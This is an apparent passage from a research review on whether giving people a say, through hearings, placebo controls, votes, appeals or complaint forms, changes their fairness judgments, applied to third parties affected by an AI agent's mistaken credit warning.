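People can rate fairness without giving up any money, so Kleine and colleagues looked at what people would do when money was at stake. They put 264 participants in Cologne, mostly students, into groups of three. Two members of each group counted the zeros on screens of zeros and ones. One had to finish twelve screens and produced 1,800 units of experimental money. The other had to finish only four, at a lower rate of pay, and produced 200. The third member, who received a flat fee of €5, divided the 2,000 units between the two workers "in a fair way". Several divisions were defensible, since the money could be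 split by the units each worker had produced, by the number of screens each had finished, or equally.

In one version, the harder worker first told the decider which division would be fair. In a second, the worker could add a written message of up to 800 characters. In a third, nobody sent anything. Each harder worker then received another 1,000 units, worth €5, and could give any part of them to the decider. The workers did not yet know how the decider had divided the money, so they stated how much they would give for each possible division.

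Workers gave an average of 103 units without a hearing, 210 when they had stated a number, and 181 when they could also write a message. Workers who had a hearing gave more on average at every possible division of the money, although the differences were unreliable where the worker would get less than a quarter. Being able to write more made no reliable difference. This suggests that an authority can win goodwill without listening for long or giving people what they asked for.

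The goodwill was directed at the person who had listened. In a further experiment with the same kind of hearing, the workers could give money to a hunger charity, and those who had spoken gave about as much as those who had not (197 and 184 units). If a hearing put people in a generous mood, those who had spoken should have given more. Speakers had given higher fairness ratings in the main experiment, but in this one the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably.

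The workers who spoke also ended up with less money, only partly because they gave more away. *Fairness and Persuasion* (2016), a companion article by the same three researchers, reported that deciders allocated significantly less to people who had stated an opinion. The average earnings imply that speakers received about 1,180 units in one version and 1,160 in the other, against about 1,290 for workers who stayed silent. Yet the speakers rated the result as fairer, at 6.8 and 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.3 for the silent workers. They could not see what silent workers in other groups had received.

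The division had no correct answer, so nobody can call the smaller allocations mistakes. But the result shows that people can prefer a procedure and its outcome, and reward the person in charge, even when the procedure leaves them worse off. An operator that finds its complainants satisfied has therefore learned little about whether complaining helped them.

Unlike in the creativity contest, speaking did not seem to raise workers' hopes here. Those who spoke thought they had much more influence on the decision than silent workers thought they had, but they expected slightly less money (about 1,230 units against 1,334), a difference that may be due to chance. Perhaps arguing that one's own work deserves a prize makes people optimistic in a way that naming a fair division does not. If so, a complaint form that asks "what happened?" may raise fewer false hopes than one that asks people to argue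 for compensation, though none of these experiments tested the wording of a form.

*The Value of Voice in an Experimental Labor Market* reports an experiment in which employers decided whether to let workers name a desired wage, then set the wage, and the workers chose how hard to work. Workers who had a say put in more effort on average, and performance was higher where employers both listened and paid well. This supports the finding that students who could give their views on their target did more work. But because the employers chose whether to listen, workers may have been reciprocating a friendly gesture as much as responding to being heard.

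### How large the effects are

The original effect on perceived fairness looks large compared with later ones. The next table shows each difference as a share of the scale's full range. The questions differed between experiments, so the comparison is rough.

| Experiment | Fairness without a say | Fairness with a say | Difference as share of scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work target, say after the decision | 2.43 | 3.15 | 18% |
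| Work target, say before the decision | 2.43 | 3.70 | 32% |
| Creativity contest, first study | 6.48 | 6.88 | 6% |
| Creativity contest, second study | 6.19 | 6.58 | 6% |
| Division of earnings, number only | 5.24 | 5.83 | 6% |
| Division of earnings, number and message | 5.24 | 7.10 | 19% |

The largest figure comes from the group that saw its target fall, so it reflects the lower target as well as the hearing. The division experiment had only about thirty deciding groups in each version, and its number-only difference on this question could be due to chance. A hearing that changes nothing probably makes a procedure seem fairer, but an operator should expect an improvement closer to the contest results than to the 1990 results. None of the later experiments repeated the 1990 design, so they do not show whether its hearing after the decision would have the same effect in a new, larger sample.

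In a more recent experiment, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) exposed participants to a fair or an unfair legal procedure, a broader contrast than having a say or not. Those given the fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. But there was again a group on whom fairness had little detectable effect: among participants who strongly blamed outside causes for the outcome of their case, the effect on trust was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The workshop's owner would have good reason to blame an outside cause, since the agent confused two firms with similar names. A fair procedure may therefore do less to win over people whom an agent has plainly wronged. This is only a possibility, because the researchers measured where participants put the blame and did not assign it, and people who blame outside causes may differ in other ways.

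### Students, small stakes and no outsiders

Most of the participants were students, and the average result can depend heavily on who took part. In the division experiment, the extra generosity came almost entirely from women, who gave 107 units without a hearing and 282 or 232 with one. Men gave a little over 100 with or without a hearing. Yet the 1990 experiment used only men and found large effects on both fairness and work. The two studies measured different things, and Kleine and colleagues had not predicted a difference between the sexes, so it would be unwise to design anything around it.

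The stakes were also low. The gifts in the division experiment rose from about 50 cents to about a euro, in a session of about ninety minutes. Workers chose them for hypothetical divisions, so they never had to decide how much to give after seeing a disappointing one. Hildreth and colleagues respond to the same criticism of their $5 prize by noting that employees in field studies react strongly to fairness even when their pay is at issue. That is a reasonable answer for employees, but it does not cover a firm that has lost an order and waits three weeks for a reply, because in the laboratory the listening, the decision and the questionnaire all took place in one visit.

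The experiments also show little about whether hearings improve decisions. The contest organisers picked winners at random, and the experimenter in the 1990 study changed the target according to a plan, so neither decision depended on what participants said. In the division experiment, the ultimatum game and the experimental labour market, real deciders could respond to what someone had said, but they were deciding how much money people should get, not whether a factual claim was true. No participant had evidence, like the workshop's registration number, that would have shown the decision was wrong.

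Finally, everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, knew that a decision was coming and had some idea who would make it. Often none of this is true of an affected third party. The participant most like a third party was the worker in Cologne who counted four screens. This worker's pay depended on the decider, but the worker could never send a message, even when the other worker could. Kleine and colleagues analysed only the reactions of the workers who had worked harder. But they asked those workers how fair the procedure was from the silent worker's point of view, and those who had sent a message rated it no lower than those who had not.

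## Studies of participation that has no effect on the decision

In 1985, the social psychologist Ronald Cohen warned that, because employers and employees have conflicting interests, employers could use a limited say as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment" without giving up any power. The same worry applies to other authorities, because if having a say makes a procedure seem fairer, the appearance of a say could make an unfair procedure seem fair. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) connects the warning to a debate about "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how they lose out.

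MacCoun also describes a lawsuit in which the lawyers agreed on a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff wanted her day in court, so her lawyer feared she would refuse the settlement. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted it. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

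The settlement may have been good, so we can't conclude that the plaintiff lost anything. But people in authority evidently know about the effect and sometimes use it. The students who gave their views on a work target too late to change it had at least heard that the decision was final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley expected the effect to be even stronger when the decision-maker hides that the hearing can't change the decision.

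### Controls that do nothing

Some of the most direct tests of a hidden placebo come from social media, where users can seldom check whether the settings that supposedly change what they see actually work. *The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, combined interviews with an online study of an experimental feed. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the control worked at random.

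Vaccaro later joined a larger experiment on the same question. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) recruited from a panel representative of US households and analysed data from 762 people, each of whom browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. One group had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and another had an identical slider that showed a random selection. A third group had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The last two groups had no control setting, and one saw posts in chronological order while the other saw them shuffled.

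These groups allowed Hsu and colleagues to test four explanations for a placebo effect.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the control to improve the feed | Those who use a slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied | Supported, but the effect is small |
| Clicking is satisfying in itself | Those who press the swap button are more satisfied | Not supported |
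| People like having a control available | Satisfaction rises even among those who never use it | Not supported |
| A shuffled feed is more interesting | A shuffled feed with no control is more satisfying | Not supported |

According to Hsu and colleagues, the placebo slider in the 2018 work raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, with a 96 per cent probability that it was below 0.45. That difference was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control, so the placebo slider made no more difference than this and may have made none.

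Only 28 per cent of the people with the placebo slider used it, which would dilute any benefit that depends on use. But dilution cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies, because even if the entire 0.13-point gain had gone to the roughly three in ten people who used the working slider, they would have gained only about 0.4 points each. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance that a person would rate their feeling of control highly from 8 to 12 per cent.

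The evidence for the expectations explanation is weaker than the evidence that the overall effect is small. Hsu and colleagues assigned the sliders at random, but participants chose whether to touch them, so those who used them may have differed from those who didn't in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Hsu and colleagues also avoided asking what people expected, because the question might have changed their expectations. They had excluded 459 people for poor-quality answers, a large number compared with the 762 who remained.

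They then looked at 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. They had recruited most of these people for follow-up experiments closer to the 2018 design. About 60 per cent of those who saw a placebo slider used it, but average satisfaction was still no higher with the working slider than with no control. People who had a slider and ignored it felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. This differs from Avery's finding that the opportunity to speak made a procedure seem fairer whether or not students used it, perhaps because enjoying a feed is different from thinking a procedure fair.

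The original slider may not have been a pure placebo. Its feed displayed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see posts they would otherwise have missed. In the 2025 version, people could scroll down to see more. If this difference explains the earlier result, participants were partly responding to a real benefit.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) give another reason to doubt that meaningless control is very persuasive. They found that letting people choose, for example their own lottery numbers, rarely made them think they were more likely to win unless choosing really did improve their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that identical options were different, and choosing only revealed that belief. The researchers had expected to confirm the popular view that choice itself makes people think they are more likely to win.

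However, if people value a hearing as a sign of respect, a credit manager who listens patiently but has no intention of withdrawing a warning might do much better than a slider that has no effect. Kim, John and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice and the Risks of Consumer Voting*, ran an experiment closer to this case, although they designed it to study the benefits of a fair vote. They told some of 404 online participants that people in the session would choose the name of a research fund, and told the others that senior academics would choose it. In fact, the experimenters picked the winning name at random.

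Among participants whose preferred name lost, those who had voted rated their satisfaction with the researchers at 6.97 out of 10, compared with 5.55 for those who had not. Among participants whose name won, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance (8.24 against 7.71). So a vote that had no effect on the decision made losing less disappointing, as long as people believed it counted. Some of the gap may reflect annoyance at leaving the choice to senior academics. But the effect was larger than any in the 2025 feed experiment, and it was largest among people who didn't get the outcome they wanted, whom an operator would most want to placate.

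### When people discover that nobody listened

The psychologist Robert Folger gave process control the name "voice" in 1977. According to Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice*, he and his colleagues introduced the term "fair process effect" in 1979 for the extra satisfaction people get from having a say. Folger also studied the opposite, the frustration effect, in which people who have a say and still get a poor result are more dissatisfied than people who had no say.

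This reaction is more likely when people suspect that the decision-maker is biased or has a stake in the result, and when others tell them that the result is unfair. A poor result alone does not usually cause it. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) acknowledge in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* that findings about voice conflict, but psychologists have generally thought that negative effects are rare. Hildreth's losing contestants, for example, had no evidence that the organisers had ignored them, and they felt better for having had a say.

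Kim and colleagues studied what happens when people do have such evidence. They proposed that a company that lets customers vote implicitly promises that their views will count for at least as much as its own, that they will vote again on similar questions, and that it will accept the result. In a pilot study, 150 people read about an ice cream shop choosing its flavour of the year. On a seven-point scale, those who read that customers could vote agreed more strongly that the shop had promised not to overrule its customers (5.22) than those who read nothing about customers having a say (3.17).

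A feedback form also raised this expectation, to 4.22, and made people expect future consultation about as much as a vote did. This is relevant to complaint channels, which resemble feedback forms more than elections. In the first of the seven main experiments, people said they would be just as upset if the shop broke an unstated promise to give customers' views more weight as they would be if it broke an explicit one. An operator therefore can't avoid disappointing people just by making no explicit promise.

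Three of the experiments compared having no vote with having a vote that the organisation honoured or disregarded. In the first, 405 people answered questions about the award for the best player in the Super Bowl, and the researchers varied how much the fans' votes counted. In the second, 300 people read about a food company, and some voted on its products before learning whether customers would keep the vote in future. In the third, 455 people answered questions about the British research ship that the public voted to name "Boaty McBoatface", before the research council overruled the vote and chose "Sir David Attenborough".

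| Experiment and rating | No vote | Vote honoured | Vote disregarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Football award: satisfaction with the league (10-point scale) | 5.47 | 6.49 (fans' votes count for 100%) | 4.03 (fans' votes count for 10%) |
| Food company: perceived value (7-point scale) | 5.42 | 5.83 (customers keep the vote) | 4.03 (customers lose the vote) |
| Ship's name: satisfaction with the council (7-point scale) | 4.38 | 4.80 (council accepts the result) | 3.26 (council overrules it) |

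In each case, disregarding the vote reduced goodwill towards the organisation more than honouring it increased goodwill. A football vote in which fans had 40 per cent of the weight or less left people less satisfied than no vote. An opinion poll left them more satisfied than those votes did, presumably because it raised smaller hopes. The ship was given the same name in all three conditions, but people liked the name least when the council had overruled a vote to choose it. In the food experiment, people who lost the vote also offered the company 16 cents of a possible $1 payment, instead of 24.

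These figures suggest when a cynical operator might find an empty vote worthwhile. The calculation assumes that a vote with no effect pleases people as much as an honoured one until they find out, and then displeases them as much as the disregarded votes did. Average satisfaction then rises as long as the share of people who find out is less than G/(G + L), where G is the gain in satisfaction and L is the loss. That threshold is 41 per cent in the football experiment and 27 per cent in the ship experiment. The calculation also assumes that laboratory ratings carry over to real disputes, and it ignores lawsuits and bad publicity. But it shows that even severe backlash can fail to deter an operator that expects few people to find out.

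Kim and colleagues recruited all their participants online, mostly asked them to imagine low-stakes situations, and told them outright when an organisation had disregarded a vote, which real organisations seldom announce. People also sometimes accept being overruled. When "Vladimir Putin" won a vote to name a ship, participants were more satisfied with the council if it rejected the name (3.95) than if it accepted it (3.13), although they still considered rejection the less fair procedure.

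Researchers looked for a similar reaction in an actual workplace by surveying 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution. They asked how much opportunity employees had to influence decisions, whether their manager used their input, and how often they spoke up. Employees with more opportunity generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input (interaction B = −0.21, p = 0.015). Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

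The researchers concluded that "pseudo voice", offering employees a say but disregarding their input, makes people stop talking and start fighting. But they surveyed everyone at one time, so they cannot tell whether disregard silenced employees or whether employees who rarely spoke assumed that nobody would listen. Most respondents also reported little disregard, and the average was 2.08 on a seven-point scale. When reported disregard was above about 2.5, the researchers no longer detected a link between having the chance to speak, speaking up more and having less conflict. The benefit of offering a say therefore seems to fade when people feel ignored, but the survey doesn't show that an ignored offer is worse than none.

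The institution's managers rated their own disregard of employees' input at 2.50, slightly higher than the employees rated it. The researchers took this as a sign that managers were deceiving employees more often than employees realised. Only 14 managers answered and the difference was barely significant, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with the experiments, in which people reacted to the disregard they could see.

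### Can empty participation be harmless?

Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts do nothing, and few people object when they learn this. Hsu and colleagues discuss "benevolent deception", which is deception that a user would endorse if asked. They imagine a platform that ignores a user with an eating disorder who asks for more dieting videos. They also cite a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of people accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, although about 21 per cent said it was never acceptable.

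A defender of hearings that cannot change the decision could add that people value telling their story for its own sake. When New Jersey introduced arbitration hearings for smaller motor accident claims in the 1980s, the share of cases the parties settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent, according to MacCoun. Litigants said that telling their side mattered more than winning or saving money. Some psychologists also consider it healthy to adjust to circumstances one cannot change. If an agent's action was correct and the affected person can do nothing about it, a sympathetic conversation might be the kindest response.

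These effects do not require deception. The New Jersey arbitrators did decide the cases, even though either side could reject the result and go to trial. Some medical placebos work even when patients know they are taking a placebo, and the students in the scheduling experiment valued a hearing that they knew came too late to affect the decision. An operator that wants only to comfort people can tell them that it will listen but cannot reopen the matter. They can then decide whether the conversation is worth having, and can look for help elsewhere.

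Affected third parties who don't know that their participation has no effect may be less likely to seek another remedy. In a study of federal court arbitration that MacCoun describes, litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was than with the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). In a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, treatment at dismissal was a better predictor of whether they filed a legal claim than the money they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure that workers felt they were treated honestly and with respect.

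These studies suggest that a satisfying hearing can lead people to give up other remedies. If the credit manager's patience persuades the workshop's owner not to call a lawyer, the construction company saves money whether or not it has corrected the warning. The findings are correlations, however, and the hearings that arbitrators and employers gave may have affected their decisions. Some of the claims that workers did not file may also have been weak, and respectful treatment is worth having anyway.

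An operator that collects complaints without acting on them also loses information. It does not learn that its agent confuses firms with similar names, so the agent keeps doing it. Complainants who realise that nobody uses their complaints may stop sending them, as the Dutch survey suggests, and the operator may mistake their silence for improvement.

A complaints channel that has no effect on decisions can also protect an operator from outside scrutiny. The operator can tell a regulator or a journalist, perhaps truthfully, that it has a complaints procedure and that most people who use it are satisfied. Craig Haney's essay "Let them Eat Due Process", which MacCoun cites, argues that Americans' preoccupation with correct procedure diverts attention from large social inequalities. MacCoun considers it debatable whether this is a fair criticism of research on procedural fairness, but it is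 a reasonable concern about an operator that reports satisfaction scores and no corrected decisions.

Hsu and colleagues point out that US and EU rules already prohibit many deceptive designs. Their example is Facebook, which let users restrict their data to friends but still shared it with outside apps that the friends used. Facebook later paid $5 billion in a settlement. But consumer rules may not help someone who is not a customer, and it is harder to prove that a complaint form nobody reads is deceptive than a privacy setting that does the opposite of what its label says.

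Reassuring a complainant is harmless only if they have no better remedy to pursue and either the agent acted correctly or the operator cannot repair the damage. The operator has to examine a complaint to know whether it meets these conditions. Once someone examines complaints and corrects the errors they reveal, complaining does affect decisions. An operator can therefore defend sending a kind reply to a complaint it has reviewed and rejected, but not sending kind replies to everyone without review.

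### When empty participation goes unnoticed

People are most likely to overlook that a control is a placebo when they can't easily check the result. A feed has no obviously correct order, so users could interpret almost any selection of posts as what they had asked for. The workshop's owner can check some things, such as whether the timber merchant has restored the credit. But if the construction company replies that it has "taken appropriate action" and the merchant still refuses credit, the owner may blame the merchant, or may think the complaint was unclear or came too late, much as users of the random controls blamed themselves.

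People who participate repeatedly are more likely to discover that their input has no effect. An employee who makes a suggestion every month will eventually notice that the manager never adopts one. A supplier may only ever have one dispute with a particular operator, and one case is not enough to show a pattern.

Comparison with other people would help affected parties judge whether they were treated fairly. MacCoun describes experiments by Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues in which having a say affected people's judgments less when they knew what others had received. The researchers attribute this to people using the fairness of the procedure as a substitute when they can't tell whether a result is fair. In a second experiment, Van Prooijen and colleagues found that participants could react most negatively when the experimenter had expressed a bias in favour of someone else. People can react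 this way only if they know about the other person and the bias.

Scattered third parties usually have no way to compare their experiences. Customers of a software company can do so in reviews and user forums, and employees can talk at lunch. But a joinery workshop reported by an AI agent has no reason to know that the same agent also reported a roofing firm in another city. If both owners received the same courteous letter and no correction, they might recognise a form reply by comparing the letters, but neither knows whom to call. An auditor could discover the problem by submitting complaints whose validity is already known.

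None of these experiments tested such people, so their greater exposure is an inference. Their lack of attachment to the operator may make them harder to placate. The risk is probably greatest where the loss is hard to see. If an agent drops a firm from a list of possible suppliers, the firm may complain about the error, receive a friendly reply and never learn which contracts it missed.

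## Experiments on appeals and complaints against automated decisions

In the older laboratory experiments, people gave their views to another person. When software makes the decision, it is less clear who is listening, and an appeal may seem more like paperwork than a sign of respect. Researchers have tested this mainly with decisions about social media posts, loans and job applications. No known experiment has studied people affected by somebody else's AI agent.

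*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports the result that fits worst with the older research. The study compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment about unfavourable moderation decisions on social media. To the researchers' surprise, no form of appeal made participants see the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

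Some participants argued in their appeals that the decision was wrong. Others objected to the goal of moderating content, to the use of automation or to the inconsistency of the whole system. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) adds that many participants asked for a human to review the case, and many did not know what to write or how to persuade a moderator.

Rechecking one case cannot settle an objection to the rules. The workshop's owner could use an ordinary appeal form to report that the AI agent confused two firms, but not to argue that a construction company should not circulate warnings about firms it doesn't trade with.

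### The right to appeal a refused loan

Three years later, another experiment found a clear benefit from appeals. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision because of time constraints. Others read that Kim could object and send new information for the original decision-maker to consider. A third group read that Kim could ask a different human to decide again from the information already on file.

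Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer than no appeal. The right to contest explained about 14 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain. The table shows the average answers to two of the fairness questionnaire's seven items, one on voice and one on influence over the outcome, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

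| | No appeal | New information, same decision-maker | New human, same information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. The appeal had its largest effect on the item about correcting the decision. That item is close to a question about whether the bank allows appeals, so some of the rise in "fairness" follows from how the researchers measured it. The comparison group read that the bank refused appeals, which may seem worse than not mentioning them, although there was little difference between refusal and silence in Hildreth's creativity contest.

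The two kinds of appeal did about equally well, but Kim could either add evidence or get a new decision-maker, not both. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports earlier findings that people consider a review less fair when the original decision-maker carries it out, so the benefit of adding evidence may have offset the drawback of facing the same person. The workshop's owner would want to add evidence and have someone new review the case, because a new reviewer who reads only the agent's file may repeat its mistake, and the credit manager who approved the warning may not check the registration number carefully.

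### Explaining the conflicting results

Atreja and colleagues point out that the moderation experiment used hypothetical scenarios and that participants' appeals could not change the unfavourable outcome. Neither feature alone can explain the result, because the loan in Kim's study was also hypothetical, and students in the 1990 scheduling experiment thought even a hearing held too late to affect the decision was fairer than none.

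A more promising explanation is that the two experiments tested different stages of an appeal. Yurrita's participants learned that Kim could appeal but never learned the result. In the moderation experiment, participants wrote the appeals themselves and gained nothing by them, like the dissatisfied students in Avery and Quiñones's experiment, who spoke a great deal to no effect. If this explanation is right, people who have never complained will think better of a complaints channel than people who have complained and lost. An experiment could test this by asking the same people about fairness before they appeal, after they appeal and after they get an answer.

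Low expectations may also have mattered. In interviews for *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, people whose accounts Instagram or TikTok had removed found the appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender users and sex workers faced especially high barriers. In an earlier study by Myers West, described in *Fair and Responsible AI*, social media users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a human. Someone with such experiences has little reason to think better of a platform for offering another appeal form. But no experiment has varied people's expectations of the platform, so this remains a guess.

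In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) contrasts the appeals with feed controls, which raised satisfaction even when they did nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who appeals a suspension can see that the account is still suspended. But the difference may be smaller than it seemed, given the later results of Hsu and colleagues.

Finally, appeals may have had a benefit too small for the experiment to detect, similar in size to the effects in the more recent laboratory experiments. The lack of a reliable improvement still counts against effects as large as those reported in 1990.

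### Do people want appeals because they correct errors?

If people want a say mainly to get a better result, as Thibaut and Walker thought, they should value an appeal more when the original decisions are less accurate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, which safeguards applicants had, and the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

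| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
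| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers clearly wanted a right of appeal, but they wanted it about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. An appeal that corrected half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. Yet the results rule out a change of more than about 3 percentage points, in either direction, in the value job seekers placed on an appeal across that range. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change under 5 points as negligible, so this is stronger evidence that the error rate mattered little than a mere failure to find a difference would be.

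The job seekers also slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions over one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. This preference did not grow with the error rate either, even though only the first arrangement lets a human notice a good candidate the AI would have rejected.

These findings suggest that people value appeals partly for reasons other than correction, such as being treated with respect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that job seekers may instead doubt that appeals work well at an employer whose system makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The descriptions gave no success rate for appeals and mentioned no delay or effort, which makes appeals easier to like.

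Strong demand for an appeal is therefore little evidence of how many errors it corrects. An operator could meet the demand with a review that almost never reversed a decision, as long as nobody published the reversal rate. A useful next experiment would be to tell participants how often appeals succeed and test whether a channel that corrects 60 per cent of mistakes attracts many more people than one that corrects 6 per cent.

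The same job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on a five-point scale and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted its legitimacy but meant to apply anyway. So participation is a poor sign of acceptance, even among people who can apply elsewhere. The workshop's owner has no such choice and might care more than a job seeker about how often complaints lead to corrections, but the hiring experiment included nobody in that position.

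### Who makes the decision

Job seekers valued a human decision-maker more than any right of appeal, but human oversight did not make the bank's procedure in Kim's story seem fairer. Half of the participants read that an employee would check any decision about which the algorithm had low confidence. They thought the procedure no fairer than the participants who read that it was fully automated, and a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that this kind of oversight has no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the human's role. The human in the job seekers' study had the final say, whereas the bank employee supervised a machine.

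People may not see a supervised algorithm's decision as a human one. In the loan experiment, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, regardless of which version they had read. Participants also had doubts about humans, and rated the bank slightly lower on consistency and freedom from bias when the employee was added. Some said that automation would at least give the applicant, Kim, a quick answer and leave time to look for a loan elsewhere.

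Human review doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make the results less accurate when they intervene. If the construction company replaced an automatic check of registration numbers with a review by a busy manager, the supplier might think the process fairer but be less likely to get the warning withdrawn.

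In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users in the United States a series of posts with decisions about whether the posts could stay up. They attributed the decisions to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of ordinary users. Because panels and juries are relatively independent of the platform, the researchers expected users to see them as more legitimate than contractors and algorithms. Users did see expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, but also as more legitimate than juries.

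The researchers had assigned the decisions at random, so the panels' decisions were no better than anyone else's, and participants were responding to the label. An operator could exploit this by describing its complaint reviewers as experts without changing how they work.

However, whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it. This fits the prediction that people with no attachment to an authority will judge it mainly by results, although these participants were Facebook users and the decisions concerned other people's posts. It also limits what a better procedure can achieve where people disagree about the right answer. The supplier's dispute has a right answer, but a firm that really defaulted might still see any reviewer who upheld the warning as illegitimate. In that case, an operator that surveyed only complainants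 would be measuring how often they won.

### Objecting to somebody else's conduct

People who flag a post are closer to affected third parties than people who appeal a moderation decision, because they are objecting to what someone else did, while those who appeal are usually defending their own posts. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 people in the United States to flag inappropriate posts in a simulation. Each person used one of 54 interfaces, which differed in how they classified violations, whether they displayed the community guidelines, whether they had a text box, and what they revealed about the moderator.

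After submitting the flag, participants rated the process for consistency, transparency and voice. Including a text box made them feel they had more of a voice, and displaying the guidelines made the process seem more transparent.

Neither finding concerns the quality of decisions, because no platform was going to review the flags. Participants felt they had a voice as soon as they had typed their objections, before anyone could have read them. The researchers also defined voice largely as how well people could express their objections, so a box for doing that was likely to score well. Participants could at least learn something true from the guidelines about how a moderator ought to decide.

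A text box can still be essential. If the complaint form offered the construction company's owner only "incorrect amount", "debt already paid" and "other", the owner could not explain that the court notice concerned a different firm. The box gives the owner process control if the reviewer has to consider what it contains, but the owner may feel just as well heard on the day of the complaint even if nobody reads it.

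Participants' suggestions went beyond the form. They wanted to know how the review works and whether reviewers are politically neutral, and to be told the result promptly. They also wanted platforms to stop people from using false flags to take down acceptable posts. Shim and Jhaver note that some people flag posts over personal grudges or coordinate with others to get a post removed. An operator that accepts complaints from outsiders faces a similar risk, for example from a competitor who wants the company to distrust the workshop.

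Platforms usually let people appeal sanctions against their own posts, but give those who flag a post few or no ways to challenge a decision to leave it up. The gap between an agent's user and a third party is similar, since the person who objects to an action has weaker rights than the person who took it. Unlike the supplier, though, people who flag posts can see what they are objecting to, and they may have lost nothing themselves.

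### Appeals that can change the decision

A few studies have looked at people who could alter an automated decision. In 2019, Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. According to *Fair and Responsible AI*, people thought the outcome fairer when they had "outcome control", the ability to correct or appeal it. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the process helping people recognise the limits of any possible division.

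This falls between an appeal and decision control. It suits a group whose members are dividing things among themselves, because they know what they want and may be able to trade, but it does not suit a factual dispute like the supplier's. The experiment suggests that people may respond better to a say that can change the result than to the appeals in the moderation experiment, which could not, though the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison to prove much.

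Changing one decision may also leave its cause in place. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues describe how Facebook's automated enforcement of its "real name" policy suspended the accounts of Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Facebook let Lance Brown Eyes change his name back. Individual appeals corrected particular cases like his but did not lead Facebook to change the system. Users eventually got the process changed by going to the press.

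The researchers then held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that had suffered from poor moderation: people of color, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Participants designed ways for users to influence moderation. Their ideas included representation for people like themselves, better communication and more compassionate treatment. The workshops show what people would ask for, but not which of these changes would reduce wrongful suspensions.

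The best evidence on actual decisions comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate each community, often with automated tools. Atreja and colleagues ran a four-month randomised experiment in a photography community with more than 29 million members. Some users appealing a permanent ban only had to reply to the ban message, as in Reddit's normal process. Others had to answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules before moderators saw their appeals.

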